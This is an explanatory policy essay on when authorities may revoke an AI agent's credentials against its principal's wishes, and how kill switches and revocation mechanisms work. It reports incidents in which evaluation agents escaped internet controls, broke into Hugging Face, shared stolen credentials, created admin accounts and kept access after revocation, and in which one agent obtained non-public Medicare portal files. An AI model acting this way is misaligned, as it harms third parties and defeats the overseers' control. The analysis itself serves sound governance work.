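# When regulators may revoke an AI agent's credentials without its principal's consent

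## What is an AI agent's credential, and who can take it away?

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as running code, sending messages or making payments, with little step-by-step human direction. It acts for a principal, the person or organisation that ordinarily controls it. To do much outside its own computer, it needs credentials, which are digital proofs (such as keys, tokens or certificates) that let it identify itself or use a service. Anyone who can withdraw those credentials can stop most of what the agent does. Ordinarily, only the principal and a few companies that deal with the principal can withdraw them. Whether a public authority should also be able to do so, over the principal's objection, became a matter of political debate in 2026.

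In July of that year, OpenAI disclosed that models in a cybersecurity test had bypassed the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broken into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two days later, according to IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, two members of Congress introduced a bill on AI kill switches. The term covers any technical means of stopping an AI system quickly, whoever operates it. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, complains that it remains unclear who activates the switch, what it shuts off and when anyone is justified in using it.

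### One agent, three credentials

Suppose a furniture maker runs a purchasing agent. Each morning the agent checks the stock of oak, glue and screws, compares prices and orders what is running short. Nobody at the firm approves the individual orders. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the US standards institute NIST, similarly describes agents as systems that make autonomous decisions and take action "with limited human supervision to achieve complex goals".

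The agent holds three credentials. The first is a model-access key, a long secret string that lets it send questions to the language model that does its reasoning. The firm got the key from the model's provider, which runs the model and can cut off access to it. The second is a payment token from the firm's bank that stands in for a card number and has a spending limit. The third is a login to the trade section of a timber merchant's website.

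The issuer grants a credential and can normally withdraw it. The relying party is the service that checks the credential before it lets the agent act. Often one company is both. The provider issues the model-access key and checks it at every call, and the timber merchant likewise issues and checks its own login. The payment token involves two companies, because the bank issues it and the merchant's checkout relies on it. Either can stop a purchase, the bank by cancelling the token or the merchant by declining it.

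Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, point out that an agent's work needs a separate decision at each boundary between one party's systems and another's, and that a valid permission at one boundary does not establish permission at the next. The merchant's login, for example, lets the agent see trade prices but does not authorize it to spend the firm's money. This is why so many parties have some control over the agent.

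Engineers use the word "principal" more loosely than lawyers do. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) defines five layers of principals, from the human user, through the organisation that deploys the agent, down to sub-agents and the tools they call. Here the principal is the furniture maker, which deployed the agent and answers for it, even if an employee typed in the shopping list.

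### Who can stop it today

Any of four parties could stop this agent, or part of its work, without asking an official.

| Party | What it can withdraw | What its power rests on |
|---|---|---|
| The furniture maker (principal) | Everything: it can end the program and give up all three credentials | Ownership of the agent |
| The model provider | The model-access key, or the firm's whole account | Its contract with the firm, and control of the servers |
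| The bank (issuer) | The payment token | Its contract with the firm, and control of the payment system |
| The timber merchant (issuer and relying party) | The login; it can also turn down any order | Ownership of the website, and its terms of trade |

Some of these cuts limit the agent much more than others. Without the model, the agent cannot choose anything, though the firm may be able to plug in another provider's model the same day. Without the payment token, it can still compare prices and fill baskets, but it cannot pay. If only the merchant shuts it out, it will buy its oak from another merchant.

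The principal's power is the broadest and has the longest legal history. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, note that a principal ends an agency at common law by withdrawing the agent's authority. They add that a principal who has presented an agent as authorised stays bound to an outsider who deals with it in good faith and has not heard of the withdrawal. If courts extend that rule from human agents to software, the furniture maker could withdraw its agent's authority at noon and still owe the merchant for an order that went through at 12:05.

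Software companies already sell this power as a product. MuleSoft, a Salesforce company, has one called Agent Kill Switch. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), an operator can use it to halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account by blocking the credentials the agent needs. It is less clear who the operator is when an agent comes built into another company's software. IT Brew asks whether the vendor or the customer's head of IT gets to use a kill switch in that case.

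An outside service can revoke an agent's access without locking out its user only if it can tell the two apart. It often can't, because many agents log in as their users. South (2025), in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a report for the standards body OpenID Foundation, calls this impersonation and recommends delegation instead, in which a token names both the user who gave the authority and the agent that exercises it. If a purchasing agent uses the purchasing manager's password, the merchant has to lock out the manager to stop the agent. With a token that names both, the merchant can block only the agent. *Delegation Rights* (2026) proposes the same separation for the user's benefit, so that account holders could end an agent's authority without closing their accounts.

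All these powers rest on ownership, contract or technical control. A regulator ordinarily does not own the agent, has no contract with the furniture maker and does not run the servers, so its power has to come from law. A competent authority is a public body with legal power over a stated matter. A regulatory override is a competent authority's binding decision to stop or limit an agent without its principal's consent. Legal power and technical control can be held separately. A provider can cut off a customer in seconds even if doing so breaches their contract, and a regulator with valid statutory power may have no technical means of stopping the agent.

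### How much to take away

A suspension temporarily withdraws a credential or permission to operate, and the party that imposed it can lift it. A revocation is permanent, and the agent needs a new grant to resume. The bank suspends the payment token if it freezes it over a weekend while looking into odd orders. Cancelling the token is a revocation, and the firm has to apply for another.

Blycha and colleagues propose a milder step than either: narrowing an agent's permissions where stopping it outright would cause serious loss. The bank might cut the agent's spending limit to £200 a day, which would let it keep buying screws for the workshop but prevent it from ordering forty tonnes of oak.

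Even a permanent revocation may not stop an agent from working. South separates revoking an agent's access from removing its identity, and warns that an agent that loses only its access may keep its registration and its trusted relationships with other services. In the example, the provider could permanently revoke the model-access key and issue a new one to the same account a minute later, and the agent would be back at work.

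Revocation can also target much more or much less than one agent. The smallest target is a single link in a delegation chain, the sequence of grants by which a principal's authority passes to an agent and on to its sub-agents. Suppose the purchasing agent shares a price-checking sub-agent with the firm's sales department. *VERA* (2026) is a design for withdrawing only the link from purchasing, so that the sub-agent loses that authority but keeps the authority it has from sales. A larger target is the agent itself, with all its credentials, and a still larger one is the firm's account with the provider, which may run a dozen other agents.

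Disabling a model is a much larger step, because it stops every customer's agents that depend on it, most of which have done nothing wrong. It may also fail to stop the agent it was meant to stop. *AI's kill switch*, an opinion piece in Gulf News, reminds businesses that stopping their own AI service does not stop every copy of a model elsewhere.

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) concludes that if an AI system escaped, neither federal nor state officials in the United States could currently cut power to its data centre both quickly and legally. Cutting the power might not work anyway, because in two recent events on-site backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection.

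In TechRadar's *Why kill switches won't contain AI incidents*, an executive at the software company ThoughtSpot argues for narrow revocation. Large organisations run thousands of connected models and agents, he writes, and shutting them all down to stop one would do more harm than the incident. He wants firms to find out which credentials and network paths each agent can reach, and to revoke access to one system without touching the rest. He works for a vendor and is writing as an advocate, but he is surely right about an agent like the furniture maker's. His argument is weaker when nobody knows which credentials an agent has picked up.

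None of these steps undoes what the agent has already done. As Gulf News notes, once an agent has sent a payment instruction to another system, stopping the agent may not cancel the payment.

### Three routes for an authority

**An order to the principal.** The authority orders the furniture maker to switch off its agent and punishes the company if it refuses. This route works only as fast as the principal obeys. It isn't specific to AI, since courts and regulators routinely order companies to stop doing things. In the closest large case, which is still undecided, California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 after several alleged cyberattacks involving its agents, claiming that the company had developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards. OpenAI was running those agents on its own account, so it was both principal and provider. Blycha and colleagues read the suit as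 a test of whether laws written for human conduct, applied after the event, can govern what agents do.

An authority can bypass the principal and **order an intermediary**, such as the provider, the bank or the merchant, to cut off the agent. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export control law against Anthropic's most advanced models. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises the episode from an article by the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein. The order went to Anthropic, not to the businesses whose agents ran on the models. An order to a bank to cancel one firm's payment token would work the same way on a far smaller scale.

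Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran want to widen this route with the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill that followed the Hugging Face break-in. They want the Department of Homeland Security to have authority to order a private company to shut down an AI model or tool, according to DW. The bill would also require frontier developers to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut down their models, according to *AI models are escaping their cages*, from Lieu's office. This requirement matters as much as the authority to order a shutdown, because a company can't carry out the order if it never built a way to do so. In Britain, the government rejected a kill-switch amendment to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, arguing that the country cannot simply turn AI off.

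In **direct revocation**, the authority withdraws the credential without needing anyone's cooperation at the time. For AI agents in general, this exists only as a proposal. *An AI 'Kill Switch'*, by the campaign group ControlAI, calls for a form of it in which governments have their own kill switches. HotHardware's *Scientists Propose An AI Kill Switch In Case Things Go Disastrously Wrong* describes a plan to put the credential in hardware by giving AI chips a cryptographic licence that a regulator would periodically renew and could revoke. Revoking the licence would stop the chip and any agent that depended on it.

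Another design uses a register of agents. *TessIndex* (2026) proposes a registry in which the owner can delete an entry, the registry can suspend it, and independent verifiers can have it removed if they find malicious behaviour. A public body running such a registry could suspend any agent's entry. Blycha and colleagues, who are promoting their own architecture, want government to have a role in owning and controlling the register, and they list "a determination of a binding authority" among the events that could trigger revocation. But a register works only if relying parties consult it and turn away agents that are not on it. The European Union already keeps a database of certain high-risk AI systems. It records that a system exists and who provides it but, according to Blycha and colleagues, does not constrain what the system does when it runs.

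One small exception to "only a proposal" is that a government can already cancel a credential it issued itself, such as the furniture maker's login to a tax portal. This keeps someone out of the government's own system, much as the timber merchant could keep someone out of its own, but gives the government no control over what the agent does elsewhere.

### The principal already answers for the agent

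Much of the work on agent credentials aims to ensure that a known person is responsible. Booth and colleagues propose linking agents to specific user identities to maintain accountability for what automated systems do. Courts and tribunals have been unreceptive to attempts to blame the software. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements.

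Blycha and colleagues share the legal scholar Noam Kolt's worry that agency law rewards firms for failing to control their agents. A principal's liability for the harm an agent does to outsiders depends on how much control the principal exercises, so a firm that exercises little might escape liability. In the ordinary case, though, the furniture maker pays for the oak it did not need, and for the damage if its agent cheats a supplier. It can also switch the agent off whenever it likes.

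The bank's contract lets it freeze the token, and the merchant owns the website and can block the agent from it. An official who wants to stop the same agent against the firm's wishes has to explain why the firm's judgement, backed by its duty to pay for the harm, is not enough.

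## When is an outside authority justified in overriding the principal?

The furniture maker would first object that its agent is its own business. The owner decides what to make, whom to buy from and how much risk to run, and leaving the orders to software does not give those decisions to the state. *The Razian Response to Philosophical Anarchism* (Gur 2024) discusses the most extreme form of this argument from autonomy, Robert Wolff's claim that authority is incompatible with moral autonomy. In Wolff's view, people stop deciding for themselves what they ought to do when they do something merely because an official told them to. Few would go that far, since it would mean that traffic police have no right to direct traffic. A milder version, which puts the burden of justification on the official rather than the firm, is much easier to accept.

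The firm can also cite its property and contracts. It can plan around the terms on which the provider and the bank may cut it off, perhaps by keeping an account with a second provider, but it can't plan that way for an official who may step in on unwritten grounds.

The official also lacks information that the principal has. If a small workshop's agent orders forty tonnes of oak, the order looks like a malfunction from outside, but the owner may know that the firm has just won a contract to refit a university library.

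Leaving control with the principal also keeps responsibility clear. An injured supplier knows whom to blame if only the firm can stop the agent, but if an official can stop it too, the firm can complain that the official acted too late or too early. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, raises a related worry in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, predicting that companies would meet the government's safety requirements and do no more, leaving "a sort of false baseline of safety".

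All of this is persuasive when the agent's mistakes cost only its owner. It is much less persuasive when somebody else pays.

### Harm to other people

John Stuart Mill's harm principle, set out in *On Liberty* (1859), holds that the only purpose that justifies using power over people against their will is "to prevent harm to others". Their own good "is not a sufficient warrant". Under this principle, an official who notices an agent overpaying for screws may warn its principal but may not stop the agent. If the agent starts breaking into suppliers' systems to read their price lists, preventing harm to the suppliers could justify stopping it.

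Mill also thought newspapers should be free to print the opinion that corn-dealers starve the poor, but that the state may punish someone who delivers it to an angry mob outside a corn-dealer's house. An agent's actions can likewise be harmless in one place and dangerous in another. An agent that looks for weaknesses in a computer system may be doing what its owner wants in a sealed test, but the same search on a hospital's network may be a crime. An override is therefore easier to defend as a response to what an agent is doing than as a response to what a model could do in the wrong hands.

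The main objection to the harm principle is that almost everything affects somebody else. If an agent finds a cheaper timber merchant, the old merchant loses a customer. Mill accepted that the winners of a competition gain from the losers' disappointment, but he denied that such losses justify interference. He limited interference to acts that harm others "without justifiable cause". But the harm principle doesn't specify which causes are justifiable, so a law on AI agents would have to name the harms that count, such as injury, theft, unauthorised access or the loss of an essential service, and say how serious they must be.

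Mill thought that harm to others was necessary to justify society's interference, but that it did not always justify it. An official might have a good reason to stop the agent and still do more damage by stopping it than by letting it continue.

### Whose judgement should count?

If an agent may well be harming other people but its owner doesn't think so, the possible harm alone doesn't explain why the official's opinion should prevail. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz addressed this question more generally in *The Problem of Authority* (2006), asking what could justify "subjecting one's will to that of another". His answer, which he called the service conception of authority, has two main conditions.

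Raz's main condition for authority is the normal justification thesis. Under this thesis, someone has authority over you if you would do better at what you already have reason to do by following their directives than by using your own judgement. Raz adds an independence condition that the matter must be one where getting the right result is more important than deciding for yourself.

A furniture maker already has reason not to let its AI agent damage other people's systems. If a cybersecurity agency has complaints from thirty victims and the firm has heard from none, the firm will probably prevent more damage by obeying the agency. When the question is whether to halt a break-in, the right result also matters more than who chose it. Neither reason to obey the agency applies to the design of the firm's chairs, because the agency has no special knowledge of chairs and the owner's freedom to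 choose has value even when the owner chooses badly.

On Raz's account, an agency may therefore have authority over some matters but not others, such as break-ins but not timber prices. An agency with no technical staff may lack it over both, whatever its statute provides. Where an agency has authority, the firm should follow its directive instead of acting on its own assessment. This is important in an emergency, because an order to stop is of little use if every recipient first reconsiders whether to stop.

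Darwall (2011), in *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption*, objects that better results are "reasons of the wrong kind" for authority. The firm's neighbour might be a retired security engineer who understands break-ins better than anyone at the firm or the agency. The firm would be wise to take her advice, but she would have no right to give the firm orders.

According to the journal's summary of Raz's article, other critics argue that political authority requires a special bond between rulers and the people they rule. Raz considers whether consent or membership of a community could supply that bond. In *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority*, Scott Hershovitz argues that the normal justification thesis fails to capture when a democratic authority is legitimate.

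The critics seem right that expertise isn't enough to justify overriding an AI agent. The neighbour lacks a public mandate, which in a democracy normally comes from legislation. This is a problem for orders that reach abroad. Mondaq's *Kill Switches In Artificial Intelligence* complains that the US restrictions on two Claude models in June 2026 cut off British users without warning, and treats a foreign government's ability to do this with a letter as a threat to national security. British users had no vote on the American law behind the letter. Under Raz's test alone, that wouldn't matter if the US officials were better judges of the danger.

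### A principal who cannot or will not act

The easiest override to defend is one that the principal would welcome. The Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) opens with a scenario in which an AI changes the passwords on its own servers, locks out the people in charge and attacks air traffic control. The article dismisses this as science fiction, and its title claims that a kill switch would cause doomsday. In more ordinary cases, the furniture maker's only engineer may be on a long flight, or the firm may have gone bankrupt and left the agent running on a prepaid account. An override in these cases would not go against anyone's considered judgement, because the people entitled to judge are absent or powerless.

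The case is harder when the owner refuses to stop the agent. Some owners will refuse because the harm is profitable, or because causing it was the agent's purpose. Holding them liable for the damage, the usual answer, can recover no more than they own. Suppose the furniture maker is worth £400,000 and its agent does £10 million of damage to other firms. Bankruptcy would limit the owner's loss to £400,000, or 4% of the damage. An owner who expects to lose only that much has too little reason to prevent the other £9.6 million of damage, and the victims have nobody else to collect it from.

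An owner's refusal to consent does not prove bad faith, because the owner may think, perhaps correctly, that the official has the wrong agent. The refusal can make an override necessary, but the official still needs evidence that the agent is causing harm.

### A principal who does not know

OpenAI had far more technical staff than any furniture maker, but in two incidents in the summer of 2026, it learned what its agents had done only after they had finished. It was running the agents for its own research and testing.

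| | Hugging Face | Medicare statistics portal |
|---|---|---|
| Agents gained access | 11–13 July | 18 June |
| OpenAI identified its agents | 20 July | By 12 August |
| OpenAI told the victim | 20 July | 10 September |
| Time from first access to notice | 9 days | 12 weeks |

The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. Hugging Face stopped the attack itself two days after detecting it, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. When Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, it had reported the attack to law enforcement but did not know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging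 Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected its own data. Three days later, OpenAI realised that the attackers were its own agents.

OpenAI had missed earlier warnings. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity inside its research systems. Staff traced the activity to a cybersecurity evaluation, and those on call advised that it need not be stopped. On 5 July, after the agents had overloaded an internal service, OpenAI took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials. It resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July, and on 8 July agents reached the public internet. The company now accepts that it could have responded sooner to some of the early signals.

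The Medicare incident was less serious but took much longer to come to light. On 18 June (early on 19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent researching medical spending obtained non-public files from an Australian government portal for health statistics. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what followed from emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament on 23 November. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review covering billions of past agent runs. On 10 September, it emailed an address that the agency responsible for Medicare keeps for security tips from the public. The agency's staff read the message almost 36 hours after it arrived, took the portal offline on 15 September and rated the impact as low. The prime minister's office learned of the incident on 19 September.

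OpenAI found no evidence that the agent reached patient records, and the deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The prime minister still complained that the company took far too long to tell the government.

Both cases show that a principal may not know what its agent is doing, but not that a regulator would have known sooner. On 16 July, an official with full power to revoke the credentials of OpenAI's agents would have had a report of an attack but would not have known whose credentials to revoke. OpenAI found out on 20 July and began containing the agents the same day, so nobody had to overrule it. In the Medicare case, the agent had finished its work nearly three months before the government heard about it, so a power to stop it would have been useless by then.

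The timelines are better evidence for duties to monitor agents and report incidents than for a power to revoke credentials. They also come from a single company, whose agents ran without the safeguards used in its public products. Much of the Hugging Face timeline is OpenAI's own account. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research published a separate analysis, but OpenAI asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

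A principal's ignorance can justify an override only if the authority knows something the principal doesn't. Even then, the authority should normally tell the principal first. If a furniture maker learns at 9.00 that its agent is attacking a supplier and switches it off at 9.05, the authority has achieved everything an override would have. There is a case for an override when nobody answers, or when the harm is happening too fast to wait for an answer.

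### Harm that spreads across many agents

OpenAI describes the Hugging Face attack as the first known case of "an automated agent collective acting offensively without authorization". Agents in separate evaluations left one another messages and shared the credentials they found, so stopping any one agent would have left the others with what it had already shared. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model regained administrator access using material that earlier agents had left behind. The next day, staff disabled 311 repositories that the agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created.

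OpenAI owned all of these agents, so in principle it could have seen the whole pattern. If the agents had belonged to different principals, perhaps none of the principals could have seen it. Imagine that 500 small firms run purchasing agents, and a fraudulent merchant tricks each agent into handing over £200 an hour of other people's deposits. That may be too little for any one firm to notice, but the total is £100,000 an hour. A bank or a payments regulator could see the pattern on the first morning.

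This is a strong argument for letting someone who can see across many agents act, though not necessarily a public authority. If all 500 agents run on one model, the provider may see the pattern first and can act under its contracts. A public authority has the better claim when the agents use several providers and banks, none of which can see or stop the whole fraud alone. But a danger that involves many agents also tempts officials to stop everything at once, which is when mistakes do the most harm.

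### Acting before a review

An authority that suspects an agent but isn't sure can review the evidence first, and leave the agent running in the meantime. Or it can suspend the agent first and review the evidence afterwards. A simple comparison of the expected losses shows when it should suspend first. It needs five quantities:

- p is the chance that the agent is doing harm.
- h is the harm it does per hour if it is.
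- c is the hourly cost of a wrongful suspension.
- t is the number of hours that a prior review would take.
- T is the number of hours that a wrongful suspension would last.

Assume for now that a review always reaches the right answer and that a suspension stops the harm immediately. If the authority reviews first, there is a chance p that harm continues for t hours, so the expected loss is p·h·t. If it suspends first, there is a chance 1−p that it has stopped an innocent agent, at a cost of c for each of T hours. The expected loss from suspending is then (1−p)·c·T. The authority should suspend first if

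p·h·t > (1−p)·c·T.

Rearranging gives a threshold for p:

p > c·T / (h·t + c·T).

In an invented example, a harmful agent does $2 million of damage an hour, a wrongful suspension costs the agent's owner $50,000 an hour, and both the review and the wrongful suspension last four hours. If the probability that the agent is harmful is 5%, waiting for the review has an expected cost of 0.05 × $2 million × 4, or $400,000. Suspending the agent immediately has an expected cost of 0.95 × $50,000 × 4, or $190,000, so the authority should suspend it. If the probability is 2%, waiting has an expected cost of $160,000 and suspending $196,000, so the authority should wait. The threshold for suspending is a probability of about 2.4%, where the two expected costs are equal.

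| Invented case | h | c | T | Suspend first if p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, prompt review | $2m | $50,000 | t | about 2.4% |
| A whole model, prompt review | $2m | $5m | t | about 71% |
| One agent, slow review afterwards | $2m | $50,000 | 18t | about 31% |

The second case differs only in how much the authority switches off. Suspending a whole model stops thousands of customers' agents at a cost of $5 million an hour, so the authority needs to be fairly confident before it acts. In the third case the authority stops one agent but takes three days, instead of four hours, to correct its mistake, which raises the threshold from 2.4% to 31%. Hearings and time limits are the usual ways to keep T short, so they affect whether the authority should act first as well as how fairly it treats the owner afterwards.

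An authority can do little about the harm, h, but it can choose a measure with a lower cost, c. A spending cap that cost the owner $5,000 an hour would have a threshold of about 0.25% if it stopped all the harm. If it stopped only a tenth of the harm, the threshold would go back up to 2.4%, and the authority would need stronger evidence to justify the cap.

The same reasoning suggests that OpenAI's staff should have paused the evaluation on 27 June. A pause would only have delayed a test, so a small chance of serious harm would have been enough to justify it. But the activity was still inside OpenAI's own systems at that point, and the later harm to other companies was much harder to foresee than it seems now.

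### What the calculation leaves out

**Justified suspensions also cause losses.** The formula includes the loss from stopping an innocent agent but not the loss from stopping a harmful one. A harmful agent may also be doing useful work, and a harmful model almost certainly is. The Indian Express' *What is a kill switch* (2026) makes a similar point about power grids and financial systems, which are so interconnected that shutting them down abruptly is hard to do safely.

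Suppose a suspension costs c an hour whether or not it is justified, and that T = t. Stopping a harmful agent then saves only h−c an hour, and the rule becomes p·(h−c) > (1−p)·c, which simplifies to p > c/h. For the single agent, the threshold rises only from 2.4% to 2.5%. For the whole model, it rises to 250%, which no probability can reach. Switching off the model would cost $5 million an hour to prevent $2 million of harm, so it would be a mistake even if the authority were certain. The 71% threshold in the table omits the cost of a justified suspension and is therefore much too low. For whole models, this omission matters more than any other.

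The formula also assumes that harm accumulates steadily and that money can repair it. An agent that publishes stolen medical records may do all its damage in a minute, and nobody can make the records private again. The authority therefore has reason to act before publication on less evidence than the formula requires, because a suspension achieves nothing once the damage is done, as it was in the Medicare case. A wrongful suspension can also cause irreversible harm, for example if a firm misses the deadline for its largest contract and never recovers.

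The formula doesn't account for rights. At a threshold of 2.4%, the authority would stop about forty innocent agents for every harmful one. The total benefit might still exceed the total harm, but each of the forty owners would have lost the use of their property because of somebody else's suspicion. Stopping an agent could also close its owner's business, which airport security doesn't usually do to a passenger, so people's acceptance of airport security doesn't show that they would accept this. Because the formula only compares totals, it also provides no compensation to owners with a fair claim to it.

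The estimates may also be wrong, and the official who makes them may be the one who wants to act. If the true harm in the first example is $200,000 an hour rather than $2 million, the correct threshold is 20%. An official who believed the higher figure would suspend the credentials on evidence that is far too weak.

Very large harms make this worse. Frazier cites a poll in which six in ten US adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI will "someday destroy humanity". If an official sets h in the formula to the loss of humanity, the threshold falls almost to zero, and nearly any suspicion would justify suspending nearly any agent. The authority needs a minimum standard of evidence that doesn't fall as the imagined harm grows.

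### Conditions for an override

An override is justified only if it has **a trigger defined in advance**, before anyone has a particular agent in mind. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) compares AI shutdowns with the safety systems at refineries and chemical plants, which halt a process when they detect a hazardous condition. Engineers can choose a pressure limit before the plant opens, but there is no comparable measure of harmful conduct by an AI agent. A statutory trigger will therefore involve more judgement, though it can still specify the kind and severity of harm. Rozenshtein, as summarised by Small Wars Journal, criticises the June restrictions on the grounds that the US government has enormous power over frontier AI and no coherent standard for when to use it.

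The authority also needs **sufficient evidence** that this agent is causing the harm or is about to. The amount required should depend on how harmful a mistake would be, as the thresholds of 2.4% and 71% suggest, but it should never fall below a set minimum. People who expect sudden, catastrophic harm have a serious objection, because strong evidence may arrive too late to use. That is a good reason to accept weaker evidence for a short suspension that does little harm, but not to shut down a whole model on a guess.

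**Necessity** means that the principal, the provider and other private parties cannot or will not stop the harm in time. Writing in *Reason*, Thierer accepts that companies may sometimes have to shut down their own systems, but thinks it "very unlikely" that officials could use the AI Kill Switch Act to stop a cyber intrusion immediately. The Hugging Face attack supports his view, since the victim ended it before anyone had identified the agents. But it is little evidence about cases where a principal knows what the agent is doing and lets it continue.

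The authority should then choose **the narrowest effective measure**. Narrow measures sometimes fail, and the authority may find out only by trying them. OpenAI revoked its agents' credentials on 5 July and made some repairs, but within a week agents were inside Hugging Face. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model most responsible. With hindsight, the first measure was too narrow. But a regulator that always began by stopping the model would do great damage in the many cases where blocking one credential is enough.

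Some critics doubt that even the broadest national measure would work. Hale (2026), in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*, covers the British government's rejection of an AI kill switch under a headline warning about systems built in the United States. This doubt is a good argument against relying on a British switch to prevent a global catastrophe, but a weak one against a British order to a British bank to freeze one agent's payment token.

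**Reversibility** is a reason to suspend an agent's credentials rather than revoke them, and to store its records rather than delete them. After the attack, OpenAI (2026) deactivated and encrypted its research model and restricted access to it, so the company could still study or restore it. An authority that isn't yet sure should also choose steps it can undo, though lifting a suspension won't bring back the customers a firm lost while its agent was off.

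Thierer would reject the power even with all these conditions. He argues that a government switch over any information technology is "an extraordinarily dangerous capability if it's abused" and a threat to free speech. A 2010 American proposal for an emergency switch over the internet failed partly because of similar fears. Somebody independent must be able to enforce the statute's conditions, or they won't protect the furniture maker from officials who would ignore them.

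## What does revoking credentials do to a running agent?

Revoking an agent's credentials does not stop or change the agent's program. The furniture maker's purchasing agent would keep running on the firm's computer, comparing prices and choosing what to order. The revocation would affect it only when it next presented a credential and the relying party rejected that credential. If the relying party doesn't check whether a credential has been revoked, or checks against old information, the agent carries on as before. An official who orders a revocation therefore needs to know who has to act and how long the order will take to have any effect.

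### Ways to withdraw a credential

| Mechanism | What the issuer does | What the relying party must do | Longest delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-lived token | Refuses to renew it | Read the expiry time | The rest of the token's life, usually minutes or hours |
| OAuth revocation | Cancels the token | Ask the issuer whether the token is still valid | None if it asks every time; otherwise the rest of the token's life |
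| Certificate revocation list | Publishes a new list | Download the list | Until the next download, often hours or days |
| Online certificate check | Changes its answer about one certificate | Ask about that certificate | As long as the relying party reuses an old answer |
| Status list | Changes one entry in a published list | Download the list | Until the next download |

A **short-lived token** needs the least cooperation. The issuer gives the agent a token that works for, say, 15 minutes, and the agent keeps requesting new ones. To stop the agent, the issuer refuses the next request. The relying party reads the expiry time in the token, so it doesn't have to contact anyone. But as South points out, an agent's task may last longer than its first token, so many agents also hold a longer-lived refresh token that they use to get new ones. An order that cancels the current token but not the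 refresh token stops the agent for a moment at most.

OAuth is the standard behind most screens that ask whether an app may use your account. Under **OAuth token revocation**, the software holding a token asks the issuing server to cancel it. The server can also cancel tokens without such a request, as it would after an official order. Some services check every token with the issuing server and refuse a cancelled one at once. Others check only the token's signature and expiry time, so they accept a cancelled token until it expires. Liu, Yu and Zhang observe in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (2026) that the OAuth standard already allows for some servers learning of a revocation later than others. Cancelling tokens also does little to stop an agent that operates a web browser as a person would. South warns that such agents bypass the controls on software-to-software access, so the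 website would have to end the browser's logged-in session too.

Certificates often last for months, so waiting for them to expire is impractical. A certificate authority, the company that issues them, can publish a signed **certificate revocation list** with the serial numbers of those it has withdrawn. Relying parties keep a copy and use it until the next one is due. The **Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP)**, which is usually faster, lets them check a single certificate with the authority's server, which replies "good", "revoked" or "unknown". But many browsers accept the certificate if no reply arrives, so an attacker who can block the request can defeat the check.

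A **status list** does a similar job for verifiable credentials, which are signed digital statements that the holder can show to anyone, for example that an agent may spend up to £500 for a named firm. The issuer publishes a long row of ones and zeros, with a numbered place for each credential, and withdraws a credential by changing its digit. Relying parties download the whole row, so the issuer doesn't learn which credential they are checking. The World Wide Web Consortium's standard for these lists supports both suspension and revocation.

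In every row of the table, the issuer revokes the credential and the relying party checks whether it is still valid. No row includes a regulator. A regulator can order the issuer to revoke the credential, but if the relying party never checks, the regulator will need to send it an order too.

### What an agent can do in the meantime

Suppose an agent takes 20 actions a minute using a 15-minute token. If the issuer revokes the agent's authority just after the agent receives a fresh token, and nobody checks the token's status, the agent can take up to 300 more actions. If the relying party refreshes its status information every five minutes, the agent can take up to 100.

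*VERA* gives a general formula for this window, v × (TTL + δ), where v is the rate at which the agent acts, TTL is how long the relying party trusts its stored information, and δ is how long the revocation takes to reach the source the relying party checks. With a five-minute refresh and a 30-second delay, an agent that takes 20 actions a minute can take up to 20 × 5.5 = 110 actions after the revocation. The table leaves out that delay, and its averages assume that the revocation comes at a random point in the refresh cycle.

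| Arrangement | Most actions after revocation | Average | Checks or renewals a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15-minute token, no status check | 300 | 150 | 96 |
| Status refreshed every five minutes | 100 | 50 | 288 |
| One-minute token, no status check | 20 | 10 | 1,440 |
| Status checked before every action | 0 | 0 | 28,800 |

Surapani and colleagues favour something close to the last row, in which the system decides whether to allow each tool call when the agent makes it. They also list enforcement at that moment among the main problems not yet fully solved. Frequent checking makes every relying party depend on the issuer's server. If the server fails for ten minutes, relying parties must either reject every agent that uses it, almost all of them legitimate, or admit them all, including any whose credentials the issuer has just revoked.

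The number of actions an agent takes is a poor guide to the damage it does. One hundred £50 orders for screws would cost £5,000. A £200 daily limit on the payment token would hold the loss to £200 a day, however late the merchant learned of the revocation, so a spending limit set in advance may protect people better than faster revocation. A spending limit would not stop an agent from copying a hospital's records.

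The delay also changes when an authority should act before a review. The earlier calculation assumed that a suspension stops the harm immediately. If it takes d hours to work, suspending first prevents harm only for the remaining t−d hours of the review, and the threshold becomes

p > c·T / (h·(t−d) + c·T).

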